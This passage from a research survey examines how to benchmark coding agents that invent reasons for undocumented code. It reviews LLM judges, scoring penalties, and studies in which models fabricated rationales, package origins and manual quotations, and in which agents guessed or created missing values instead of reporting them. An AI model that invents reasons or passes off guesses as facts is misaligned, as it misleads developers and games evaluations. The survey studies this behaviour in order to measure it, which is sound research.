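This method needs a record to remove, so it can't check an answer about code that was never documented. It also can't show that a reason is false. An agent that keeps giving the same reason after the record is removed may have invented it or remembered it from training.

### What automatic checkers can judge

Checking every claim by hand is slow, so several research teams have automated parts of the work. *HalluJudge* (Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses an LLM judge to check AI-written code review comments. The judge compares a comment's claims with the diff and scores the mismatch from 0 (fully aligned) to 4 (completely misaligned). Under the paper's definition, a comment is a hallucination if even one of its claims is unsupported. In one example, a comment warns that a change allows an attack on the database, but the change doesn't touch any database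 code.

They tested the judge on 143 comments from the software company Atlassian, of which human annotators had marked 32 as hallucinated. They reported the F1 score, which combines precision (how many of the flagged comments are really hallucinated) and recall (how many of the hallucinated comments the judge flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best version had Gemini 3 argue for and against the comment being supported before deciding, and it scored 0.85. A simple prompt scored 0.82 and cost $0.009 per comment. The best score with GPT-5.1 was 0.76.

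HalluJudge would be much less useful for "why seven?" because it is given only the diff. It would probably flag the invented outage, but also the real reason from pull request 212, since neither is in the diff. Giving it the issues, pull requests and other records might solve this, but the published test did not include them. The prompt would also need a separate category for labelled inferences, which go beyond the evidence by design.

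*Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) checks claims about behavior more formally. A model translates an agent's explanation into logical statements, and a program tests whether the required conclusion follows from them. The method confirmed the agent's reasoning in 13 of 20 cases in which code used a variable before giving it a value. It also caught six of eight wrong judgments about whether two pieces of code were equivalent. The researchers left it to future work to check the statements against the code itself, so a false statement could still go undetected.

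In one of those errors, which resembles an invented reason, an agent assumed that two functions were exact opposites because of "common C++ programming patterns". A reader can check that assumption against the functions, but reading the code can't settle a claim about an outage, so even a complete version of this method could not judge one. Tools that compare summaries with code, the subject of *Hallucinations in LLM based Code Summarization Unveiling Detection and Mitigation*, have the same limit.

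Liu and colleagues tried to detect hallucinations using signals such as the model's confidence and how strongly each part of the code change influenced its wording. For commit messages, the best single signal had an AUROC of 0.62, and a combination of signals reached 0.75. They trained and tested these detectors only on messages labeled as hallucinated or not, which left out the "unsure" messages, where many unverifiable reasons would be.

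Recognizing an abstention is easier because the evidence is in the answer itself. Xie and colleagues used an LLM judge for this. Three judges agreed with each other 92.3% of the time, and the judge's decisions matched human annotators' decisions 84% of the time. But their definition of abstention includes answers that express uncertainty or essential caveats. "I found no stated reason, but my guess is two minutes of cover" could therefore count as an abstention, although it is a labelled inference. A classifier for why-questions would need to separate abstentions from labelled inferences.

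| Checker | What it examines | Could it judge a claim about the author's reason? |
|---|---|---|
| HalluJudge, by Tantithamthavorn and colleagues | A comment and the diff | Only with the project's records added, which is untested |
| Formal checking, by Sistla and colleagues | The logic of an explanation | No |
| Confidence and other signals, by Liu and colleagues | Mainly the code change and the model's own calculations | Untested on reasons that need outside checking |
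| Abstention judge, by Xie and colleagues | The wording of the answer | No, but it could detect that the agent declined to give one |

### Answers that are hard to classify

Some answers present a reason as a guess and then treat it as fact: "The author probably wanted to survive a server switch. That is why they chose seven." The first sentence is a labelled inference, but the second states it as fact. "That would explain the seven" would have kept it a guess. Liu and colleagues gave each code review comment the most serious label that applied to any part of it. Under that rule, this answer contains a fabricated rationale. Longer answers have more chances to include one, so it makes sense to record a label for each claim as well.

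A generic benefit is harder to classify. "Seven retries make the client more reliable" may be true, but it describes the code's behavior and doesn't explain why the author chose seven. "The team chose seven to make the client more reliable" is a claim about history, so it needs a record. Many answers are ambiguous, such as "the limit is seven to improve reliability", which could describe either an effect or a motive. The marker can test a reason by replacing seven with three or twelve. If the reason fits those equally well, it explains at most why the client retries. Markers should agree in advance on how to label ambiguous wording, because agents could use it often.

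An agent may also state the true reason from memory. Karan et al. warn that models may have seen their 30 decisions in training, since the projects are public. Suppose the tester has deleted the explanation in pull request 212, and the agent still says the backup server takes two minutes. This counts as a fabricated rationale, although the agent may not have invented it. The marker should label it separately as unsupported but matching the deleted record, which leaves open whether the agent remembered the reason or guessed it.

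## Scoring answers and checking the grader

After a grader labels the claims in each answer, the benchmark converts those labels into scores. The points given for each label can determine which of two agents scores higher and whether inventing a reason raises an agent's score.

### How marks for detail reward an invention

Suppose a judge gives up to five points each for accuracy, completeness and specificity, as in Code-QA-Bench. One agent, asked why a limit is set to seven, answers, "I found no stated reason." The judge might give it five points for accuracy but only one each for completeness and specificity, because the answer explains nothing and names no files, for a total of 7 out of 15. Another agent answers that the team raised the limit in `client.py` after an outage in March, when the client gave up before the backup server was ready. Even if the judge doubts this story and gives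 it two points for accuracy, it can earn full marks for completeness and specificity and finish with 12.

These marks are hypothetical, but the same thing can happen whenever detail earns points whether or not it is true. SWE-QA's marks for completeness carry this risk. It exists even if the judge has no bias towards long answers. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 LLM judges and found almost no link between an answer's length and the judge's preference for it. The invented story wins because the marking scheme gives points for dates and file names. A simple fix is to give points for detail only when the code or a record supports it.

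Training a model on such scores makes the problem worse. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) warns that rewarding verbosity and confidence over accuracy pushes a model toward detailed fabrications.

### RubberDuckBench deducts more for false statements than for omissions

*RubberDuckBench* (Mohammad, Ayad and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter scheme. It has only 15 questions, five each for Java, Python and C++, from 13 open-source projects. The researchers started with reviewers' comments on pull requests. Most of the comments they sampled suggested small edits or discussed what the program ought to do. They kept those that required reasoning about the code, which made up 23% of the sample for Java, 35% for C++ and 49% for Python. A model rephrased these comments as questions, and three of the researchers had to agree on each one.

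One question concerns `std::map`, which C++ programs use to store values under keys. They can look up a value with `at`, which reports an error if the key doesn't exist, or with square brackets, which add an entry for the missing key. A reviewer asked about the use of `at` in a pull request, and the author replied that the function was `const`. A `const` function can't change the object it belongs to, so it can't use square brackets here. The researchers turned the exchange into a question about how the two operations differ in this code. An answer starts with seven points and loses some for each fault.

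| Topic | Points | Deductions |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the operations differ | 2 | 1 if the answer doesn't say; 2 if it says they don't |
| Keys that don't exist | 3 | 1 for omitting how the operations treat them; 1 for omitting that this code never looks one up; 2 for implying that it might |
| Use in a `const` function | 2 | 1 for omitting that the function is `const`; 1 for omitting that square brackets can't be used there |

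Under these rules, a blank answer would keep two points, while an answer that said only "there is no difference" would keep one. The rubric therefore scores a false statement below a blank answer, as a test for invented reasons should. But it has the same gap as RepoProbe's checklists, because a correct answer could add an invented reason, such as that the team chose `at` after a crash, and still earn all seven points.

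Each rubric took an average of 12 person-hours. The researchers wrote small programs to demonstrate the correct answers, drafted the rubrics individually and in discussion, and refined them using a sample of models' answers. At that rate, rubrics for 100 questions would take 1,200 hours. Items with no recorded reason should take less time, since they can all share one rubric, which requires that the answer not state a reason as fact. The slow part for these items is the search that shows the reason is missing.

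The researchers ran 20 models, mostly from 2025, three times on each question. Grok 4 scored highest, at 69.29%, and the average was 60.17%. Grok 4 scored significantly higher than only the seven lowest-ranked models. No model gave a fully correct answer in all three runs on more than two questions.

On average, models made false statements on 58.3% of the questions. The total score did not show which models made more of them, even though false statements carried heavier deductions. OpenAI's o3 made false statements on 10 of the 15 questions but came fifth with 64.93%. DeepSeek-R1 made them on only seven but scored 54.40%, because it lost points mostly for leaving things out.

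All 15 questions are about how code behaves, what value a variable has or how fast something runs. They test reasoning about code, so the 58.3% does not measure how often a model invents a reason when none was recorded. A false statement about `at` may also be an ordinary mistake. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reserves "hallucination" for output that is both confident and unfounded, and says that hallucination is still difficult to tell apart from ordinary error. Newer models may also make fewer false statements.

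### Three rates, and why a benchmark needs all of them

An agent that always abstains has a fabrication rate of zero, so a benchmark also needs two rates for the recorded items:

- Accuracy on recorded items is the share of recorded items for which the agent gives the recorded reason.
- The wrongful abstention rate is the share of recorded items on which the agent says it can't find or determine the reason.

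Take a set of 60 recorded and 40 unrecorded items. Agent A always answers. Agent B sometimes abstains, not always correctly.

| Result | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded items: right | 45 | 40 |
| Recorded items: wrong | 15 | 5 |
| Recorded items: wrongful abstention | 0 | 15 |
| Unrecorded items: right to abstain | 0 | 30 |
| Unrecorded items: fabricated | 40 | 10 |
| **Accuracy on recorded items** | 75% | 67% |
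| **Wrongful abstention rate** | 0% | 25% |
| **Fabrication rate** | 100% | 25% |

A benchmark with only recorded items would put Agent A ahead, 45 to 40, and miss its 40 inventions.

The wrongful abstention rate is also needed, because two agents can have the same accuracy and fabrication rate but differ in how often they give wrong reasons on recorded items. For example, an Agent C could match B on the unrecorded items and also get 40 recorded items right, but answer the other 20 wrongly, while B abstains on 15 and answers 5 wrongly. C would then give developers four times as many wrong reasons on recorded items as B. Of the three rates, only the wrongful abstention rate would differ, at 0% for C and 25% for B.

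Some wrong answers on items with a recorded reason may also be inventions, if the agent made up a reason without opening the record. The fabrication rate leaves these out, so they need a separate count. Claims that markers can't settle also need a rule. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) did not count a citation as fabricated if nobody could check it, then repeated the analysis with all such citations counted as fabricated. Its main conclusion held both ways. A benchmark for why-questions could also report its fabrication rate both ways.

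### What a penalty does to a single score

People who compare agents usually want one number. Suppose a right answer or a right abstention earns +1, a wrong or fabricated answer −1, and a wrongful abstention 0. Agent A then scores 45 − 15 − 40 = −10, and Agent B scores 40 + 30 − 5 − 10 = 55. This reverses their order and puts B 65 points ahead.

This number depends on the mix of items as well as on the agents. An agent that always abstained would score 40 here, behind B but well ahead of A. If unrecorded items made up more than about 54% of the set, it would also beat B. A benchmark builder could easily end up with such a set, because Sun and colleagues rarely found a written explanation for the selected alternative. A random sample of questions like "why seven?" might consist almost entirely of unrecorded items. The three rates don't change with the mix, which is a good reason to publish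 them next to any total.

The size of the penalty also determines when guessing is worthwhile. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs k points and an abstention earns 0. An agent that has probability p of being right can expect this many points from answering:

p − k(1 − p)

The expected score from answering is above zero when p, the chance of being right, is greater than k/(1 + k), where k is the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, any chance of being right makes it worth answering. With a penalty of 1, the agent should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. Penalties of 3 and 9 raise the threshold to 75% and 90%.

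Awarding points for correct abstentions also raises how confident an agent must be for answering to score better than abstaining. Suppose an agent has a reason in mind and knows that the records contain either that reason or none, and let p be the probability it assigns to the records containing that reason. Under the scheme used to score A and B, the agent can expect p − (1 − p) points on average for answering and 1 − p for abstaining. Answering therefore scores better only when p is above about 67%, compared with 50% if abstentions earned nothing.

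The probability in these formulas is the chance that the marker will accept the answer, which on a why-question is the chance that a record supports the reason. An agent might be 80% sure that an outage explains the seven, because outages often lead to such changes. But if it has found no record of an outage, it should expect the marker to count the answer as fabricated.

### How ordinary marking encourages guessing

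Most benchmarks have no penalty for wrong answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare language models to students taking an exam where wrong and blank answers both earn nothing, so guessing can only help. They examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine was SWE-bench, the coding benchmark on which SWE-bench Verified is based. The tenth, WildBench, gave at most partial credit for "I don't know".

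OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that models still make things up partly because benchmarks reward guessing. Developers select and tune models using these scores, so a model that guesses will look better than an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty. Adding a few special tests for invention won't change much if the main benchmarks still reward guessing. Better search won't remove the problem either, because, as the paper points out, some questions have no available answer. Unrecorded items are designed to be questions of this kind.

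Their remedy is to state the penalty in the question. They instruct the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and tell it that a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. This penalty is the threshold formula solved for k.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on four models with 4,326 short factual questions. It also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The table shows average scores when the prompt didn't mention any marking rule.

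| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Score with −1 per error | Same score with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The safeguard raised every model's score under scoring that penalized errors, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a company that looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

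Telling the models about the penalty also helped. GPT-5's score without the safeguard rose from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But with stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had never answered. This shows overconfidence under a stated penalty, but not how often current agents invent reasons for code, because the questions were trivia with known answers and the models are about a year old.

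A stated penalty also makes the test less like ordinary work, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, because a developer who asks "why seven?" rarely adds a scoring rule. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* found that even permission to abstain reduced fabricated citations in every group of questions, including unanswerable ones. To estimate the everyday fabrication rate, a benchmark should therefore ask each question without mentioning a penalty or permission to abstain. It could then repeat the question with the penalty stated to see whether the agent can abstain when told to.

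### How much credit a labelled inference should earn

These schemes sort answers into right, wrong and abstaining. An answer such as "I found no stated reason, but the waits add up to 127 seconds, so my guess is about two minutes of cover" doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. Kalai and colleagues leave scoring such hedged answers to future work.

This answer arguably deserves full credit on an unrecorded item. It contains everything a correct abstention does, and the arithmetic may help the developer decide whether to change the limit. If it scored lower than a bare "I don't know", agents would learn to leave out useful ideas.

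The argument for giving a labelled guess no credit is that it doesn't answer a question about history. Readers may forget the "probably", or leave it out when they paste the guess into a commit message. Full credit is also easy to exploit. Suppose Agent A puts "probably" in front of all 100 answers. If right guesses on recorded items still earn a point, wrong guesses lose no points and guesses on unrecorded items earn full credit, its score rises from −10 to 85. It then beats Agent B's 55 without having searched any harder.

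Partial credit, such as half a point, is a compromise that still rewards a helpful guess, but the fraction is arbitrary. At half a point, an agent that always guessed would score 20 points on the 40 unrecorded items.

Most of the problem comes from the recorded items. When a record states the reason, an agent that only guesses has failed to find it, so the guess should count as a wrongful abstention. Under that rule, Agent A's 100 "probably" answers would earn 40 points, the same as abstaining every time, even with full credit for guesses on unrecorded items. A reasonable scheme would apply this rule to recorded items. On unrecorded items, it would give full credit to guesses that also say no record was found and half credit to a bare "probably". It would also report the share of labelled inferences separately, so that readers can recalculate the score with other weights.

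The judge also has to apply the scheme as written. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that most of the judges it tested were biased against answers containing expressions of uncertainty, even though the expressions didn't affect correctness. Judges have improved since then, but a builder can easily check for this bias by adding and removing "probably" in a sample of answers.

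### How far to trust an LLM judge

Mohammad and colleagues marked all their models' answers by hand. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when graders give identical scores. Three of the researchers, grading independently, reached 0.991. LLM judges reached only 0.709, with errors of over 20% in some cases, so the researchers didn't use them for the results. The human figure is probably higher than outsiders would achieve, because the graders had worked on the paper and had detailed rubrics.

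Newer judges do better on some tasks. Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments in March and April 2026. On JudgeBench, where one of two answers is objectively correct, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the reference labels 95.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.875. On MT-Bench, which uses people's preferences between answers, the best judge agreed 84.9% of the time, but with a kappa of only 0.511. Some judges ranked very differently on the two benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, was fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. Since the judges mostly compared pairs of answers, these figures don't measure how well they would spot a fabricated reason in a single answer.

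Raw agreement would be especially misleading for that task. If 10% of answers contain a fabricated rationale, a judge that never flags anything would agree with human markers 90% of the time, but its kappa would be zero. Repeating the judgment wouldn't reveal the problem, because this judge would give the same verdict every time. In Norman and colleagues' tests, two judges gave very stable verdicts while clearly favoring answers in one position.

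Giving the judge the source text may matter more than which model is used as the judge. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) compares how well three judges check claims with and without the source text. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad claims a judge flags and the share of good claims it leaves alone, so chance is 50%. The judges scored 57% to 59% without the source and 78% to 80% with it. The most expensive judge without the source did far worse than the cheapest judge with it.

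One of their examples is a wrongful abstention. A system was asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and it replied that its sources didn't contain the answer. A judge that saw only this reply passed it all three times. When the judge also saw the sources, it found a passage with a price range and flagged the reply. A judge marking "I found no reason for seven" could make the same mistake unless it has the project's records.

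Kumar and colleagues also found that the most relevant 11% of a source was nearly as useful for finding errors as the whole source. To check a cited reason, the judge may therefore need only the cited pull request and a few related texts. This finding helps less with checking abstentions, because the reason could be in any record the judge didn't receive.

An incomplete record can even make a judge worse. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether judges could catch answers that cited outdated internet standards. The judges saw the title, date and abstract of both the old and the new standard. In 24 cases, the researchers also showed them a record with the replacement deleted. From the texts alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each caught 23 of the 24 errors. With the incomplete record, Gemini caught one and GPT-5.5 caught nine. Changing the record's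 wording from "in force" to "no replacement recorded" didn't help, although the new wording was true. When warned that the record was incomplete, both models caught most of the errors it had made them miss, but false alarms also returned.

A benchmark's "unrecorded" label could have a similar effect, though nobody seems to have tested this. If the annotators missed pull request 212 and an agent cites it correctly, a judge given the label "no reason is recorded" may mark the citation as fabricated even when its input includes the pull request. It would be safer to have the judge check the cited text before it is given the label.

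### Correcting a rate for the judge's mistakes

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* reports that most pipelines in 2026 treat the judge's verdicts as true or correct them only roughly. If people have marked a sample of the same answers, one line of arithmetic gives a better correction.

Checking the judge requires its sensitivity, the share of fabricated answers it flags, and its specificity, the share of other answers it correctly leaves unflagged. Suppose sensitivity is 0.9, specificity is 0.8, and the judge marks 700 answers about items with no recorded reason, of which 200 are fabricated. It flags 180 of the fabricated answers and wrongly flags 100 of the other 500. The observed fabrication rate is therefore 280 out of 700, or 40%, while the true rate is about 29%.

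Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend working backward with a formula from 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that gives (0.4 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.2 / 0.7 ≈ 0.29.

The judge's sensitivity and specificity are estimates too, which adds uncertainty to the corrected rate. Suppose the judge marks 200 answers, and people have separately marked 100 fabricated and 100 non-fabricated answers to measure its errors. Lee and colleagues' method then gives a margin of about 13 percentage points either way, compared with about 7 if one wrongly treats the judge as perfect. Most of the added uncertainty comes from the specificity, so it would be better to mark roughly twice as many non-fabricated answers as fabricated ones. The formula also fails if the judge is no better than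 chance, because sensitivity and specificity then add up to 1 and the formula divides by zero.

The correction still works if fabrication is more common in the main test than in the human-marked sample, as long as the judge makes each kind of mistake equally often in both. That condition can fail when the judge marks different agents. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example where a new system is really 2 points better than the old one, but the judge is 3 points less likely to recognize its good answers. The new system then appears a quarter of a point worse.

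Invented reasons could easily cause larger differences in the judge's accuracy between agents. Suppose one agent fabricates reasons for 30% of unrecorded items without citing anything, while another fabricates them for 40% but cites a real commit each time. If the judge catches 90% of the inventions without citations and 60% of those with them, and wrongly flags 20% of each agent's other answers, the measured rates are 41% and 36%, so the agent that fabricates more appears to fabricate less. People therefore need to grade a sample of each agent's answers and correct each agent's rate separately.

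A small benchmark may be simpler to score without an LLM judge. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on people's preferences between chatbots, and none was accurate enough to beat a plain estimate from the same number of human marks, though the correction helped on an easier task. People can mark every answer for a set with only 40 items that have no recorded reason. An LLM judge is worthwhile mainly when there are many agents or repeated runs to mark.

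## What agents do when the reason or fact is missing

No published study appears to have asked coding agents to explain code when no reason was recorded and counted how often they invented one. How often current agents do this, including the models of late 2026, is therefore unknown. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026) is similar in design, with 32 items that pair an issue with a repository that can't contain the answer. But the agent's task is to find relevant files, not to explain why the code was written.

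The most closely related results come from a tool that summarizes reasons from project records and from models that had to justify a decision without seeing those records. Experiments on agents that lack a fact they need for an edit are less closely related, but they show more about when agents abstain.

### Summaries built from project records

Sun and colleagues searched 63 commits for stated reasons, then built a tool called Argus to automate the search. Argus collects the commit message, comments, issues and pull requests linked to a commit. A language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, labels the sentences that state a goal, a need or an alternative, then writes a short summary of each from the labeled sentences. If the model labels no sentence as a need, Argus leaves the need out of its output, which amounts to abstaining.

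The researchers developed the prompts on 13 of the commits and tested Argus on the other 50. Argus found 93.2% of the labels the human annotators had given (its recall), but only 51.4% of its own labels were correct (its precision). The annotators had found no need or alternatives for many of these commits, so the test also shows what Argus did when there was nothing to report. The last two columns of the table combine the study's counts.

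| Component | Sentences Argus labeled | Wrongly labeled | Test commits with none recorded | Of these, commits for which Argus wrote one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 137 | 32 | 2 | 2 |
| Need | 130 | 79 | 25 | 9 |
| Alternatives | 52 | 44 | 45 | 9 |

Argus stated a need for nine (36%) of the 25 commits that had none on record. This is the closest available figure to a fabrication rate for code, but it is rough. With only 25 commits, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 55%. Argus also follows a fixed sequence of steps rather than deciding where to look, as an agent would.

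The mistakes also differ from the invented outage described earlier, because Argus built its summaries from real sentences that it had mislabeled. One commit to Spring Boot, a Java framework, tidied up existing code, and the need was to remove an unnecessary package. The model instead labeled as the need a complaint from an issue that debug mode was not logging certain events. In the OkHttp issue about the Android crash, it labeled one user's suggested workaround as an alternative, although the app already used it, according to the next sentence.

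An agent that made this kind of mistake could cite a real issue containing the sentence it relied on, even though nobody in the issue gave the complaint as the reason for the commit. Only 12 of the 311 sentences that Argus labeled came from texts unrelated to the commit, so its mistakes came mostly from discussions about the change.

The researchers' scoring was lenient toward this problem. They rated each summary on how much of the recorded reason it covered and how much unsupported information it added, and gave coverage twice the weight because they considered omissions more harmful. They also rated a component only if the annotators or Argus had produced one, so Argus got no credit for correctly leaving one out. Someone deciding whether to lower a retry limit might prefer the opposite weighting.

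Twelve programmers found the summaries helpful in 29 of 35 ratings. They saw the commit message, the code change and the summary, but not the issues or pull requests, so they often could not tell whether a reason was true. One noticed that a rationale "did not match the commit", and three wanted to know where the reasons came from.

### Reasons written without the records

A model that sees only the code change has even less information about why it was made. In the early study *Commit Messages in the Age of Large Language Models*, Lopes, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT a change to Android code that replaced a call to `deactivate()` with a call to `close()`. They asked for a commit message and a justification. ChatGPT replied that `deactivate()` was no longer the correct method in the current version of Android.

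ChatGPT attributed the March 2010 change to the method being obsolete, but the researchers found that Android's developers didn't declare it obsolete until July 2012. In their own message, the programmer described the old call as a probable copy-and-paste bug.

ChatGPT supplied a justification for all 108 changes in the main test. The researchers found what they called hallucinations in six of its messages (6%), and another 38 (35%) missed the point for lack of context such as a bug report. Neither figure measures how often ChatGPT invented a reason. The researchers judged 83% of the messages correct, but they counted a message as correct if it described facts that a reader could infer from the code change, so a reason that fitted the change but wasn't the author's could pass.

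In another example from the paper, a programmer had removed some data from a log message, and ChatGPT wrote that the change protected users' privacy. The issue behind the change was about reducing the size of the logs. When the researchers mentioned the issue, ChatGPT rewrote the message to match. Both reasons fit the code change, so nobody could tell which was right without the issue.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions*, tested models on larger decisions, such as whether to run parts of a program as separate processes. They collected 100 decisions from Stack Overflow and GitHub, and the arguments people had given for them. They gave five models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, each problem and decision without the arguments, and asked for the rationale. The discussions all took place after the models' training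 data ended, so the models could not have memorized them.

The researchers tried a direct request, a prompt that led the model through advantages and disadvantages, and a group of five cooperating agents with web search. The table shows averages over the five models.

| Method | Model's arguments that matched people's | People's arguments that the model gave | Model's arguments of uncertain correctness | Misleading arguments |
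|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 27.8% | 62.7% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| Step-by-step prompt | 23.7% | 68.4% | 4.6% | 2.3% |
| Five agents | 26.7% | 71.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |

The models came up with roughly two thirds of people's arguments without seeing them, which is good evidence that their guesses are useful. But a reader would not know which guesses to believe, since only about a quarter of the models' arguments matched people's. The researchers classed most of the rest, between 64% and 69% of all the models' arguments, as "helpful", meaning correct but not raised by the people. A helpful point is good advice about a design, but it becomes a fabricated rationale if the answer presents it as the team's reason for choosing that design.

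The low rates of misleading arguments therefore measure how often the models were wrong about software, not how often they invented reasons for past decisions. For example, GPT-3.5 wrote that separate processes would use resources more efficiently, which leaves out the overhead of passing data between them. Some of the unmatched arguments may also have been real reasons that people didn't write down. Because every decision came with stated reasons, the study can't show what the models would have done with an unexplained decision.

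Models don't always add a reason. Many of the descriptions that Gemini 3 Pro wrote for Karan et al. left out the reason, as with the Hadoop change described earlier. For a change to Cassandra, a database, the model listed several new ways of handling log files without mentioning that they were meant to improve performance. Karan et al. don't report how many descriptions left out the reason.

The results may differ because Lopes and colleagues asked for a justification and Zhou and colleagues for a rationale, while Karan and colleagues asked for the decision. However, the models and the decisions also differed, so comparing the studies can't confirm this. Giving one model the same undocumented commits with both kinds of request would test it.

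### Agents that lack a value they need

In the closest experiments with real coding agents, researchers withheld a fact rather than a reason. Mohammadi and colleagues generated small projects with eight groups of files, where each group depended on a random number stored in a separate file. They deleted all eight number files, hid the tests and asked agents to do the work. The agents had no way to work out the numbers, so the right response was to say the numbers were missing.

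The table shows what each agent did. Opus, Fable, Sonnet and Haiku are Anthropic models, Codex CLI is OpenAI's coding agent, and opencode is an open-source agent that ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

| Agent | Model | Runs in which it said it was blocked | Proceeded in another way | Created the missing file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Opus | 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Code | Fable | 6 of 8 | 2 | 0 |
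| Claude Code | Sonnet | 2 of 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Claude Code | Haiku | 1 of 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Codex CLI | GPT-5 | 0 of 8 | 8 | 0 |
| opencode | GLM-5.2 | 0 of 6 | 6 | 0 |
| **Total** | | 17 of 46 | 26 | 3 |

Agents reported being blocked in 37% of runs. The most blatant inventions were in the three runs in which Haiku created a missing file. Agents that proceeded in another way could also guess a number and write it straight into the code. The researchers don't say how many of these 26 did so, or how many left a visible placeholder.

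Eight runs per model is very few, but the extremes are too far apart to be chance. A model that reports being blocked in all eight runs probably has a true rate above 63%, and one that never does probably has a true rate below 37%. The four Anthropic models all ran in Claude Code, so the differences among them come from the models, not the program around them. The result for GLM-5.2 is less certain because the researchers excluded opencode from a related experiment after it searched for its task in the wrong folder.

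An agent might also behave differently if it realizes that the missing file is part of a test. To check this, the researchers ran Haiku another 96 times, and in half of those runs a placeholder marked the value as withheld for a trial. Haiku reported being blocked in eight of 48 runs in one half and five of 48 in the other, a difference that could easily be chance. This is mildly reassuring for anyone designing a test with planted gaps, but it covers only one model, which rarely stopped in either condition.

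These percentages don't carry over directly to why-questions. Fabrication could be less common there, because an agent answering a question can simply say that the reason isn't recorded, while an agent editing a file is under pressure to write something. But a missing reason is harder to notice than a deleted file, and an invented reason won't fail a test, as a guessed number eventually will.

### Requests that nobody can satisfy

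Dasu and colleagues gave 17 open-weight models 270 programming requests that were impossible to satisfy, such as using a software package that does not exist. In 54% of responses, the models wrote code based on something false or nonexistent, with rates ranging from 23% for the best model to 90% for the worst. They refused in 31% of responses and gave a sound answer in the other 15%, for instance by correcting a misspelled package name. The models answered in one go without tools, so they couldn't look anything up.

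From the smallest models to the largest, the rate of invention fell from 84% to 32% for requests that contradicted a theorem or themselves, but only from 88% to 61% for requests about plausible things that didn't exist. Asking for an unrecorded reason resembles the second kind of request. An outage could have led to a limit of seven retries, so a model can't rule this out by reasoning alone. It has to check whether anyone recorded an outage.

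The models also invented sources and origins, which is close to inventing a reason. Such details can discourage readers from checking. MiniMax-M3, the model with the lowest rate of invention, was asked about a nonexistent package for cleaning up text from users and said the package came from Microsoft. gpt-oss 120B supported a false claim about processors with a made-up quotation from an Intel manual.

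The model gave no warning in about two thirds of the inventions. In another 19%, it said the thing might not exist or the task might be impossible, but wrote the code anyway. Dasu and colleagues counted these as hallucinations too, which makes sense for code that someone may run. For a why-question, some answers of this kind would be labelled inferences, so the 54% reflects a stricter standard than a fabrication rate would.

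Other general tests suggest that more reasoning does not necessarily help. AbstentionBench found in 2025 that training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average. The results from Dasu and colleagues are mixed. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model invented something for 68% of the impossible requests, compared with 37% for a coding model of the same size without reasoning training, but the best model overall was also a reasoning model. SYCON Bench, also from 2025, found that models often went along with a false premise in a user's question even when they could identify it as false. Neither AbstentionBench nor SYCON Bench included questions about why code was written, and newer models may do better on both.

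### Why models fill the gap

One explanation is that models are under pressure to answer. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that agents will act when asked to, and Kalai and colleagues trace similar behavior to benchmarks that reward guessing. Dasu and colleagues' results on how requests are worded also fit this explanation. Models invented something for 64% of impossible requests that read like an internal documentation task, compared with 43% of those that began "I'm learning" a programming language.

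That comparison is only suggestive, because each request appeared in only one wording, so the groups differed in their tasks as well as their tone. The wordings ranked in the same order after the researchers adjusted for the type of request, but the 21-point gap has a margin of 13 points either way. A better test would ask an agent the same question about the same line in several tones.

The question itself may also mislead the model. "Why did the team choose seven?" presupposes that the team had a reason, just as a request to use a package presupposes that the package exists. SYCON Bench is the most relevant evidence, because the models it tested sometimes accepted a premise that they could identify as false, so ignorance can't be the whole explanation. But the premise of "why seven?" is usually true, since somebody probably did have a reason, and the mistake is to assume that the agent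 can know it. A tester could isolate the effect of the question's wording by comparing it with a neutral request to report what the records contain about the limit.

A third possible explanation, poor searching, must account for some invented reasons, since an agent that never opens pull request 212 can't report its contents. But it can't account for all of them. Argus had the linked records and still misread them. In the experiments by Mohammadi and colleagues, agents tried to open the missing files more often as the researchers withheld more facts. Many looked for a value, failed to find it and continued without it.

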